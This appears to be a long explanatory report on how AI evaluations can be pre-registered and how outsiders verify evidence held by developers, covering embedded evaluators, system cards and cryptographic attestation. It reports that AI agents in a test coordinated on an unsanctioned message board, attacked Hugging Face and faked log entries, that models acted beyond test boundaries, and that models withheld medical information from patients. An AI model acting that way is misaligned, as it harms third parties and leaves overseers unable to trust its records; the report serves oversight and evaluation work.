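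The eligibility rule has to be exact enough that a stranger could apply it to any new release. Otherwise the researcher could reject an inconvenient model as unsuitable and wait for another. Thomas and colleagues recommend naming the model families in advance, setting limits such as a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score, and stating what share of unusable answers would disqualify a model. For someone who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026, the median wait for a new model from the four companies in the study would have been only about ten days.

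They tested the protocol on two questions with known answers. In one task, models judged whether peer reviews were written by a human or an AI. The 100 reviews dated from 2020, before the public had access to such models, so the correct AI-written share was presumably zero. In the other task, models read a person's food diaries for two consecutive days and judged on which day the person had eaten fewer calories. Nobody had intervened between the two days, so the second day should have been lower in about half of the 100 pairs.

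Thomas and colleagues ran both tasks on 20 models with 11 configurations, some neutral and others deliberately leading. They counted a result as hacked if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or judged the second day to be lower in at least 53% of the pairs. For every hacked result, they checked whether the same configuration also produced a hacked result on the next model released.

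| Test | Hacked results | Did not carry over to the next model | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews, all models | 23 | 17 (73.9%) | 53.5% to 87.5% |
| Food diaries, all models | 44 | 32 (72.7%) | 58.2% to 83.7% |
| Both tasks, first model after registration | 7 | 6 (85.7%) | – |

The last row comes from their own use of the protocol. They registered the study on 25 March 2026, and xAI released Grok 4.20, the first eligible model, six days later. Seven configurations had produced hacked results on the previous model, GPT 5.4, but only one did so on Grok 4.20. The registration did not list GPT 5.4 as a pilot model because OpenAI had released it shortly before. The omission did not make the result look better, since if the comparison starts from GPT 5.3 instead, none of the five hacked results in the published data carried over.

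A researcher who knows the protocol could try to beat it by registering whichever configuration gave the most extreme result, or whichever had worked on the most models so far. With either strategy, at least 60% of hacked results still failed to carry over. When Thomas and colleagues looked at each company's models separately, the share was at least 50%, though the samples were small.

### How much of the effect is noise

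With 100 pairs of diaries, a model that guessed at random would reach the 53% bar about 31% of the time. It would then miss the bar on the next attempt about 69% of the time, and the protocol would appear to have stopped a manipulation when there had been none.

Coin flips are only a rough comparison, because every model judged the same pairs. The study's own data provide a better one. In the diary task, 44 of the 184 usable results (24%) met the threshold. If success on one model had no bearing on success on the next, 76% of the hacked results would fail to carry over by chance. The actual figure was 72.7%, so the diary task gives no evidence that the next model resisted manipulation in particular. The test on Grok 4.20 gives no such evidence either, because chance would produce six or more failures out of seven roughly half the time.

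Few of these hacks would have been worth publishing anyway. By the study's calculation, a result in the diary task must reach 59% to be statistically significant. Only two of the 184 results did, both from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had also given some invalid answers.

In the peer-review task, by contrast, 23 of 197 usable results (about 12%) met the threshold. Chance would predict that 88% of those fail to carry over between models, but only 73.9% did, so some of the manipulation evidently transferred. Four of the six results that carried over came from prompts that presented the reviews in batches of ten, which inflated the count on three models released in succession: Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

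Thomas and colleagues report that the share stays high under other thresholds, except very small ones. This doesn't rule out noise, because a higher threshold also makes lucky results rarer and harder to repeat. Their confidence intervals are also probably too narrow, because they treated the results as independent observations even though the 11 configurations share the same items and next model.

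The protocol is still useful, because a second run on a new model exposes false results whether they came from luck or manipulation. The best evidence for it is a comparison that Thomas and colleagues do not emphasise. In the diary task, a researcher free to choose among the 11 configurations after seeing the results could have cleared the bar on 15 of the 18 models that gave usable answers. One who had committed to a single configuration that worked on the previous model would have cleared it only 27% of the time. As Thomas and colleagues say, most of the protection comes from the commitment, and much less from any tendency of new models to be harder to fool. A strongly leading prompt might still work on one model after another.

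### Claims about what a model can do

The next-model protocol is for research in which the model is an instrument, like a thermometer, and any good one will do. It does not suit a claim about a particular model's ability. If the question is whether GPT-6 Astra can find security flaws, running the registered test on its successor answers a different question. (The protocol does suit general claims such as "frontier models cannot do this", which ought to hold for the next frontier model too.)

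For claims about a particular model, the tester can hold back the tasks instead. She develops her prompts and tools on practice tasks, registers the configuration and scoring rule, and then runs the model once on tasks she has not used before. Carro and colleagues similarly suggest separating the tests a team uses to follow progress during development from those it saves for the final model. An outside evaluator can also register a plan before the developer grants access to an unreleased model, though a developer cannot credibly do the same with a model it has already been running.

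Fresh tasks matter because evaluators can legitimately try many prompts during elicitation and pick the best. Suppose 11 prompts are equally good, and the model's true success rate with each is 50%. If their errors are independent, the highest of the 11 scores on a set of 100 tasks will average about 58%, purely by luck. Reporting 58% would be wrong, but running the chosen prompt again on new tasks would give an unbiased estimate.

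What the plan needs to fix depends on the claim:

- To show that a model can do something at least once, registration adds little, because one success that others can inspect is enough.
- For a success rate or a comparison between models, the plan should fix the tasks, the number of attempts and the scoring. METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol differed only in how it scored cheating, so whoever chooses such a rule after seeing the results can choose the headline.
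- For a claim that a model cannot do something, the worry is that the tester gave up too early. The plan should commit her to a minimum effort and to a rule for when to stop.

### A worked case of deviations

Gringras (2026), in *IatroBench*, offers an unusually frank record of how a study departed from its plan. Gringras, a physician, asked whether language models withhold medical information from patients that they would give to doctors. In one scenario, a patient with ten days of a sedative left asks how to taper off it safely, and in the matching version a psychiatrist asks on a patient's behalf. Six models produced 3,600 responses to 60 such scenarios. Gringras registered eight hypotheses before collecting this main set of data, and an appendix to the paper compares the registered plan with what happened. The main differences were:

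| Registered plan | What Gringras did | What it means for the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed scoring of every response in the main run, with pilot data excluded | Used 785 detailed scores, of which 540 came from a pilot and 245 from the main run | Most of the main evidence comes from data that the plan ruled out |
| No system prompt | Added a generic one ("You are a helpful AI assistant.") | Probably minor, but the models saw a different input |
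| Average the scores for each scenario and exclude empty answers when testing whether models omit important information | Used individual responses and gave empty answers the worst score | All six models show the effect as analysed, but only five do under the registered test |
| Test the gap between doctors and patients for each model | Did so, and added a test across all models | The combined result is an addition, and three of five models pass on their own |
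| Use a statistical test to separate models that lack knowledge from those that withhold it | Described the patterns in words | The finding is descriptive |
| Check the detailed scoring against physicians, and revise it if agreement is low | Did not run this check | The accuracy of the main measure remains uncertain |

The last row matters most. Claude Opus 4.6 did the detailed scoring, including of its own answers. The two physicians marked 100 responses, but they used the rubric of a different AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, and detailed scores exist for only seven. On those seven, Opus's average omission score was 1.43 on a scale from 0 to 4, while the physicians' averages were 0.14 and 0.00. The rubrics differ and seven responses is a very small sample, but the registered check was meant to catch this kind of discrepancy. The average gap between answers to patients and answers to doctors is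 0.38 points by Opus's scores and 0.22 by Gemini's, both statistically significant. By Gemini's scores, however, most of the gap comes from Llama 4, and Opus's own answers show almost none. It is reasonable to accept that models gave patients somewhat less information in these scenarios, but which models do this, and by how much, remains uncertain.

The registration also made it harder to drop unsupported predictions from the paper unnoticed. Gringras had predicted that models with more safety training would show larger gaps, but the data did not support this (the correlation was 0.10 among five models). The data also did not support a prediction about which kinds of medical advice models leave out.

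A study that lists many deviations from its plan can look worse than one that lists none, which is unfair if the second study had no plan.

### How many evaluations have a registered plan

Registration is routine in medicine, where the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov holds more than half a million entries. For AI evaluations, *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of public evaluation records. Its records have a field for a link to a pre-registration, which was filled in for none of the 635 benchmarks. The paper gives the figure as 0.0%, and a single link would have rounded to 0.2%.

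The empty registration field in Reuel and colleagues' records does not show that nobody registers AI evaluations. They fill the records mostly by automatic collection from existing databases, and they explain that commitments made before a test belong in separate registries, to which a record can link. The only other field they name as completely empty is whether a benchmark is still maintained, which their software does not collect and developers would have to fill in voluntarily. The lack of registrations may therefore reflect the collection method as much as what evaluators do. Benchmark records are also an awkward place to look for registrations, because a benchmark is a set of questions that many teams use, while a registration belongs to one team's study.

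The figure does show that someone who looks up a benchmark in these records will not find a registered plan there. Plans exist elsewhere, including those of IatroBench and of Thomas and colleagues. Reuel and colleagues pre-registered their literature review. Carro and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute has said it uses pre-registration, though a plan that stays inside an institute does not help outside readers. To get a trustworthy adoption rate, someone would have to search the registries for AI studies and compare the number found with the number of evaluations published in the same period.

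### The case against pre-registration

Much good work on AI begins without a hypothesis. Someone plays with a new model, notices something odd that no plan could have predicted, and follows it up. Søgaard and colleagues (2023), in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, warn that registration may bias the study of language technology towards confirming hypotheses and make researchers less willing to take risks. They also worry about flag-planting, in which people register ideas mainly to claim them. Vaccaro replies that registration allows exploration as long as researchers label it, and that a surprising result becomes more credible if a registered follow-up confirms it. This is a good answer as long as journals and funders value exploratory work. If they start treating work labelled "exploratory" as weak, researchers will have a reason to present their discoveries as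 predictions, which registration was meant to prevent.

A more practical objection is that a detailed plan takes time to write, and a team may find halfway through that it registered a poor analysis. An evaluator who has a short time with an unreleased model might reasonably prefer to spend it testing. But most of the work in PREP-Eval's first three phases is planning that a competent team would do anyway, and the median wait of ten days for a new model is short compared with the time a paper usually spends in peer review. It makes sense to set stricter requirements when more depends on the result. A ministry choosing a system for every hospital in the country should expect a registered plan, but registration shouldn't be necessary for a researcher looking for bugs.

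Some economists have argued that registration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. They think it suits traditional experiments, whose high cost already discourages people from running them repeatedly. Vaccaro argues instead that cheap experiments need registration more, because nothing else limits how often people rerun them. She points out that systematic reviewers register their plans even though the studies they will analyse are already published. The comparison supports registration as a discipline, but it gives less support to treating it as proof that the plan came first, because reviewers too can see the results before writing their plans.

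Rerunning published code can show that the reported method leads to the reported result, but it doesn't reveal the alternatives that the researcher tried and abandoned. Publishing the code therefore doesn't replace registering the plan, though some say it is enough because anyone can rerun an AI experiment. Registering a single configuration also doesn't show that a result would hold for other prompts and models. Researchers can address this by registering a range of configurations and a rule for combining the results.

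The hardest objection to answer is that pre-registration can give false assurance. A team can register a test that measures the wrong thing, register after peeking at the results, or register many plans and cite the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues note that AsPredicted, a popular registry, blocks near-duplicate plans, and that the Open Science Framework eventually makes registrations public, but someone determined to cheat could get around both. The label "pre-registered" may then make readers trust a study more than it deserves, especially if they never open the plan.

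Calling a study "preregistered" gives little assurance until someone has compared the plan with the paper. The reader needs to check whether the plan predates the model or at least the results, whether its main measure is the one behind the paper's headline result, and what happened to the predictions that the paper does not mention. A policymaker cannot do this for every study she reads, so a journal or review body would have to do it and publish its findings.

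## Checking evidence that the developers control

A journal can compare a registered plan with the finished paper only if it can see both. With advanced AI, the developer usually holds the model, the records and the tests, and decides who can see them. Outsiders can still check a lot by reading what the developer publishes, testing its products, or working inside the company on agreed terms. Closer access lets them confirm more, but it also gives the developer more say over what they study and publish.

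### What only a developer holds

| Held by the developer | Claims that depend on it |
|---|---|
| Unreleased models, and the intermediate versions saved during training (checkpoints) | How capable the best existing systems are, and when a dangerous ability first appeared |
| Training data and records of training | Whether a model had already seen the questions in a test, and whether training rewarded bad behaviour |
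| Logs of internal use | What AI agents have done inside the company, and how much of its work they do |
| Unpublished tests and details of safeguards | Whether the tests were hard enough to reveal a danger, and whether a monitor would notice misbehaviour |

Anyone can check a claim that a chatbot on sale gives bad medical advice by asking the chatbot, but checking a claim that training never rewarded a model for deceiving its makers requires records that very few outsiders have seen. Developers often describe even their training data only in outline. The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from Stanford CRFM, a university centre that grades developers' openness, says that OpenAI describes some of the ways it acquires data but that the exact methods are unclear. A description like that is not enough to establish whether a model scored well because it had memorised the answers.

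### Reading a system card against a standard

System cards are public, so reading one takes no permission, but it helps to know what should be in it. STREAM is a checklist for one kind of result, benchmark tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew it up after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Suppose a card reports that a model answered 41% of the questions in a virology test, and concludes that the model gives novices little help. STREAM's six parts lead a reader to ask:

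1. Threat relevance. Which threat does the test bear on, and what score would have ruled the dangerous ability in or out? Does the card show a sample question and answer?
2. Construction and grading. How many questions were there, and who wrote the marking rules? If an AI model did the marking, did anyone compare its marks with a human expert's?
3. Elicitation. Which exact version did the testers use, which safeguards were on, and what did they do to get the model's best performance?
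4. Performance. What were the average and the best score, how uncertain are they, and how many runs do they come from?
5. Baseline. How did people do on the same test, and who were they? If there is no human comparison, why not?
6. Interpretation. What result would have changed the developer's conclusion, and did it register that in advance? How long did staff have to interpret the results before launch, and did anyone disagree?

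The elicitation questions matter most when the score is low, since refusals or half-hearted testing could also explain the 41%. Small changes to a test can also mislead readers who know the original. McCaslin and colleagues mention that OpenAI turned a published multiple-choice benchmark on laboratory protocols into open-ended questions for its o3 model. That made the test harder and more realistic, but the new scores are not comparable with the old ones.

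Like VERSIO-AI, STREAM covers how tests are reported, not which tests are chosen. It also cannot show whether the reported numbers are true. McCaslin and colleagues themselves note that Volkswagen manipulated its emissions tests. A careful reader of a card can establish what the developer claims and the grounds it gives, and can point out gaps.

Some reviewers see more than the card. When METR reviewed the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave it the unredacted text, and METR (2026) judged the redactions by four criteria, including their general scope and whether METR agreed with the reasons given for them. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), its review of Anthropic's February risk report drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Readers of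 such a review learn whether a competent outsider found the argument sound, but the outsider is still mostly judging evidence that the developer produced. METR (2025), an early review of this kind, lists evidence ranging from capability tests to the observed behaviour of deployed models, and much of it was already in Anthropic's public report.

### Testing through the public interface

Anyone with an account can question a released model in an app or through an API, which lets other software call the model. Outsiders choose the questions, keep the results and publish without asking anyone, and others can repeat the test. This is the best way to confirm how a product behaves for customers. It can also refute a developer's claim that its safeguards always block a certain request.

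An outsider tests the whole product, including filters and instructions that she cannot see. When the product refuses to answer, she does not learn whether the underlying model could have answered. Her test is therefore little evidence of what someone could do with a stolen copy of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The developer may also hide most of the model's reasoning, or not release its most capable model.

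On the other hand, testers who rely on public access owe the developer nothing. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) classifies a developer's own tests as first-party, contracted research as second-party, and research without any contract with the developer as third-party. This definition of third-party is narrower than the usual one. Under it, an evaluator who signs an agreement to see an unreleased model gives up some independence, which is a reason to value public testing even where deeper access exists.

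### Access before release

For some years, developers have let selected outsiders test models shortly before launch. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes these tests as a way to confirm or add evidence to the company's claims about capabilities and safeguards, and to guard against blind spots. Evaluators may get versions with weaker safeguards, which lets them measure abilities that the public product's safeguards would hide.

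A typical result comes from Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, meaning covert pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. It compared GPT-5.6 Sol with recent OpenAI models and pre-release checkpoints. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports no evidence that Sol "poses substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the tested baselines". This cautious comparison would hold even if all the models were equally risky.

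Pre-release testers have limited time before launch. The UK's AI Security Institute once considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which are available earlier and resemble the one that the developer will deploy. *UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* acknowledges that defining similarity precisely is an open scientific question. If the developer keeps training the model after the test, a claim about the proxy may not hold for the deployed model. Tests also have to keep up with changes in how models are used. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, which tells you little about an agent that works for hours with tools.

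Even a perfect pre-release test misses what happens earlier. OpenAI says the main model in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was a research model that the company never meant to release, so no pre-release test would have covered it. Apollo Research (2026) warns that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify rigorous claims about loss of control.

### Working inside the company

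An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, with access to its systems and staff. She can read logs that the company would not publish, compare records, and ask the people who ran a test what they left out. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators keep in the largest banks. Unlike those inspectors, whose powers come from the law, an embedded evaluator gets her powers from a contract with the company she examines.

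An early trial at OpenAI shows why the contract matters. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's own agents. Escorts accompanied both researchers, and their OpenAI laptops stayed in the building. They found flaws and gave OpenAI a 61-page report. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* explains that they had agreed to publish only a broad summary, and could not independently disclose what OpenAI redacted from it. OpenAI told them that it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches, so outsiders have only OpenAI's word that those flaws are fixed.

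In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for evaluators who could publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed their "editorial independence" days later. But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters article in The Indian Express, cited two people who said both companies were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. The talks with Anthropic had apparently progressed by 8 October, and the company announced its terms a week later.

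Anthropic has three tiers of access, which CNA describes in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table lists the main terms that the companies, evaluators and press have described, with a dash where they described none.

| Arrangement | Scope | People and duration | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
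| Anthropic, narrow tier (SecureBio) | One chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | – | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Anthropic, middle tier | More information than the narrow tier | – | No approval needed; evaluators can publicly challenge redactions |
| Anthropic, top tier (METR) | Risks, incidents and company practices, with access close to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Six people; no end date given | No veto over findings; narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly challenge |
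| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people, four months | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study, of monitoring, still under negotiation | – | – |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Six weeks, then about eight more planned for early 2027 | No public results on internal-only models |
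| OpenAI and Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs by studying the insides of models | – | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

METR's access at Anthropic is the broadest of these, but it excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. METR had proposed the day before the announcement that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and it promised to "openly describe the scope, access, and other limitations" of its work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Being able to challenge a redaction in public is useful because readers at least learn that a dispute exists, but they still don't see the missing evidence, as with METR's assessment of Anthropic's research pace.

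The size of the review team also matters. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that six people cannot audit a frontier lab, and that keeping up with internal documents will take most of their time. He is probably right about a full audit. Six people can check whether a particular figure follows from the records, but if they report finding no other problems, that is weak evidence, because they could read only a fraction of the records.

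The Apollo agreement is the most detailed on OpenAI's side. TheZvi quotes its terms at length, including four claims for Apollo to assess:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert human control.
- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable.

The first three claims are that something did not happen, so they are only as reliable as Apollo's search for it. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo may look only at agreed models, periods and questions. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, and Apollo must send follow-up questions about confidential matters through OpenAI. OpenAI can also withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. A finding that models have not attempted subversion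 would therefore have to be worded as "Apollo found no attempts in these models' records from these months".

OpenAI has agreed not to redact or withhold material simply because it is unfavourable. This is a real concession, but it is hard to enforce because an unfavourable fact can also be a trade secret, and OpenAI is the one that gives the reason for withholding it. Apollo's best protection is that it is allowed to explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

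Under a separate rule, Apollo may publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week in May. If Apollo can confirm this from the logs, it can publish the finding as its own. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation, and if OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. An attestation is better than an anonymous remark because it puts the company's name to a statement that others may later prove false. But it is still the developer's word, so it counts as first-party evidence even when it appears in an outsider's report.

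### Whether OpenAI's terms meet its pledge

After Anthropic promised embedded evaluators with employee-level access, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. TheZvi argues that the November agreements fall well short of that pledge. They are brief pilots without access to Slack, where staff do much of their talking, and none includes a check on whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that the study's scope is "less expansive" than METR had proposed. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, calls the METR terms extremely narrow but considers the four collaborations a reasonable first step.

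Three former OpenAI safety researchers read the announcement as a retreat from the pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls watching auditors bargain for small improvements in access and asking colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" They know the company from the inside but may have a grievance. According to TheZvi, OpenAI had recently fired them, ostensibly over how they shared information in an outside safety collaboration.

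OpenAI presents the agreements as a first phase, with longer embedded engagements to follow, and promises "deep access" to what each study needs, including checkpoints, source code, training data and conversations with the researchers responsible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. It points out that norms for embedded assessment do not exist yet. In September it had said that developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing begins, and the November agreements do this. OpenAI also ties the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary and calls for independent assessment without specifying how to do it. TheZvi grants that the agreements plausibly satisfy the Accord.

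The critics are right that an evaluator who can see only agreed models and talk only to selected staff does not have employee-level access. It is harder to say whether OpenAI has broken its word. The company could still grant such access in a later phase, though its announcement of the pilots did not mention Altman's pledge.

### What rests on OpenAI's word in the Hugging Face case

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI and describe what they learned in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood. They took no payment from OpenAI, but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to its models. Their agreement covered seven questions, including which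 models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether the agents hid what they did.

Their report is unusually careful about the source of each fact, which makes it possible to sort them.

| Finding | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack | The investigators' own analysis of messages and transcripts from OpenAI |
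| The agents in the transcripts account for well over 95% of relevant activity on the board | The investigators' own check, in which they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript behind each |
| The last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July | OpenAI's statement, with support from Hugging Face's account and the transcripts |
| Nobody had redacted the transcripts | OpenAI's attestation; the investigators noticed no sign of redaction |
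| The main model was a research model not intended for production | OpenAI's statement |
| OpenAI's own researchers could no longer use that model | OpenAI's statement; the investigators could not query the model either |

Even the findings at the top depend on data from OpenAI. The check with 100 messages compares two OpenAI datasets, so it would reveal missing transcripts, but not a conversation missing from both. OpenAI also selected the roughly 285 transcripts that the investigators had at first, by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search was bound to find many attackers and few agents that looked at the board and declined to join. The investigators pointed out the gaps, and on their third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple rule designed to find every agent that had used the board. If the investigators had left after the planned two days, they would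 have had a much weaker basis for any statement about proportions.

The agents recorded in the logs had also tried to falsify them, a problem that financial auditors rarely face. Wijk and colleagues estimate that over 7% of the transcripts contain entries faked by agents. All the fakes they found were small experiments and easy to spot, but they cannot rule out more convincing ones.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (fragments of words), too much for the investigators to read, so they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the attacking agents were instances of the same model. It made mistakes that the investigators took some time to catch, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The investigators did not notice it lying, but they are not confident that they would have. Using a different developer's model for part of the work would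 have been a useful check.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad terms of the engagement. It limited quotations of the agents' raw reasoning to thirty in the public report, while the private report had over a hundred. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected judgement calls in drafting and redaction. They stand by their findings, but a reader may still suspect that this worry softened the tone a little.

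The agreement did not cover some of the most important questions, including whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. METR believes a full investigation of such matters could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigators also did not see OpenAI's own report before it came out, so METR cannot be said to have confirmed it. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates plane crashes, with a law requiring it if necessary.

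### Attested hardware and cryptographic proofs

Technology can replace some of this trust. Suppose an evaluator has a secret test, a developer has a secret model, and neither wants to hand anything over. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read, and can sign a statement about what ran there. Engineers call this attestation too, but here a chip signs the statement and no company has to vouch for it. A test would go like this:

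1. The developer publishes a hash (a file's fingerprint) of the model's weights, and the evaluator publishes one of the test and the scoring program.
2. Both parties send their files, encrypted, to the sealed area, where the chip computes the hashes of everything it loads.
3. The program runs the test and produces a score.
4. The chip signs a statement that contains the hashes and the score, with a key that the manufacturer built in.
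5. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's public records, and the hashes against the published ones.

If everything matches, the stated test gave the stated score on the stated model, without the developer seeing the questions or the evaluator seeing the weights. However, readers have to trust the chip's maker and the seal, and the developer may own the machine. In October 2025, academic researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail that lets someone with physical access to a server extract such keys from current processors, using less than $1,000 worth of equipment. Important tests should therefore run on a machine controlled by a neutral party.

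A zero-knowledge proof needs no special chip. The developer runs the model and computes a mathematical proof that the outputs came from the weights with the published hash. A verifier can check the proof quickly and learns nothing about the weights beyond what the outputs reveal. However, generating the proof is slow. One system published in 2024 needed up to 15 minutes to prove a single run of a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. At that rate, proving a day's work by an agent running on a frontier model would be impractical.

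Spot checks take less computation than rerunning every answer. The developer first commits to all its answers by publishing their hash, and the verifier then chooses some at random for a trusted party to rerun. If the developer has altered a share *f* of the answers, *k* checks will catch at least one alteration with a probability of about 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. With 5% altered, 60 checks give 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. Large models do not always give identical outputs when rerun, so the verifier has to allow for small differences, and a careful developer could avoid detection by keeping its alterations within that allowance.

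All three methods prove that a computation took place, but not that the test measures the right ability or that anyone tried hard to elicit it. A developer could test twenty checkpoints and publish the proof only for the one with the most favourable result. It could also serve customers a different model, unless each answer carries its own attestation. Publishing a hash of the logs every hour would prove that nobody had changed them since, which would have helped with the Hugging Face transcripts. The logs could still have been incomplete or inaccurate when the system wrote them. None of the published accounts of the autumn agreements mentions such methods.

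### Why developers keep evidence back

Developers have some good reasons to limit outside access. Each outsider with access gives thieves another way in, and evaluators are targets too. In August, METR disclosed two security incidents of its own, one involving a stolen key for public models, though it believes no sensitive information got out. Testing also carries risks. OpenAI (2026) reported that models running in special configurations at two outside testing partners had acted beyond the boundaries of the test. Such tests sometimes deliberately lower a model's safeguards to measure what it can do.

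These are stronger arguments for controlling how outsiders work than for keeping them out. The summer pilot at OpenAI used escorts and company laptops. When results could help someone build a weapon, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave the dangerous details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. The public then has to trust the institute, but doesn't have to rely on the developer alone.

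Trade secrets are more awkward, because the same facts can be valuable to a rival and necessary for judging a risk. A model's training may explain both why it is so capable and why it misbehaves. Companies worry that evaluators will take this knowledge to competitors. Measures under discussion in October included having staff watch embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working inside two labs at once. The ban would protect secrets, but it would require more evaluators, who are scarce, and prevent the same person from comparing two companies. Employees may also say less if they know a colleague is watching.

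The companies may also have less creditable motives. OpenAI and Anthropic were both heading for large share offerings. McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug maker Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for years. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

A reasonable compromise is for developers to keep sensitive information confidential but let outside reviewers reach their own conclusions. METR worked on roughly these terms for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and review non-public evidence. Each company received a private report and could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but none had editorial control.

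### Legal protection and legal duties

Researchers who test a product without an agreement may breach its terms of use, and the company may then close their accounts or threaten to sue. In 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, in *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, asked companies to protect good-faith research with a legal safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue the researchers, and a technical one, which is a promise not to suspend their accounts for the research. The Knight First Amendment Institute published the accompanying open letter in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. A year later, Stanford CRFM repeated the call for companies not to take legal action, and added that each should run a programme through which outsiders can report flaws, anonymously if they wish.

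A company's promise binds only that company, and prosecutors can still bring charges. In the United States, researchers also sought an exemption from the copyright rule against circumventing technical locks. The Copyright Office recommended against it in October 2024, largely because it thought the companies' terms and account controls hindered the researchers more than the rule did. Embedded evaluators have a contract, but they can lose their access. More than 200 researchers signed a public letter on minimum conditions for evaluators, which asks for protection from retaliation as well as control over findings.

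By December 2026, a few laws require developers to disclose some of what they hold:

- The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers of the most capable models have to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. Much of the documentation goes to regulators and stays out of public view. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself and demand access to it, including source code.
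- California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report that includes how far outside evaluators took part. They have to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also protects employees who raise concerns, but an evaluator on METR's payroll is probably not an employee in this sense.
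- New York's RAISE Act, which also covers safety plans and incident reports, takes effect only on 1 January 2027.

The California law requires developers to report whether they used outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to use any. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models goes further and expects outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access, but it doesn't explain what that means in practice. An evaluator can cite the code when asking to see training records, and the developer can reply that API access is appropriate.

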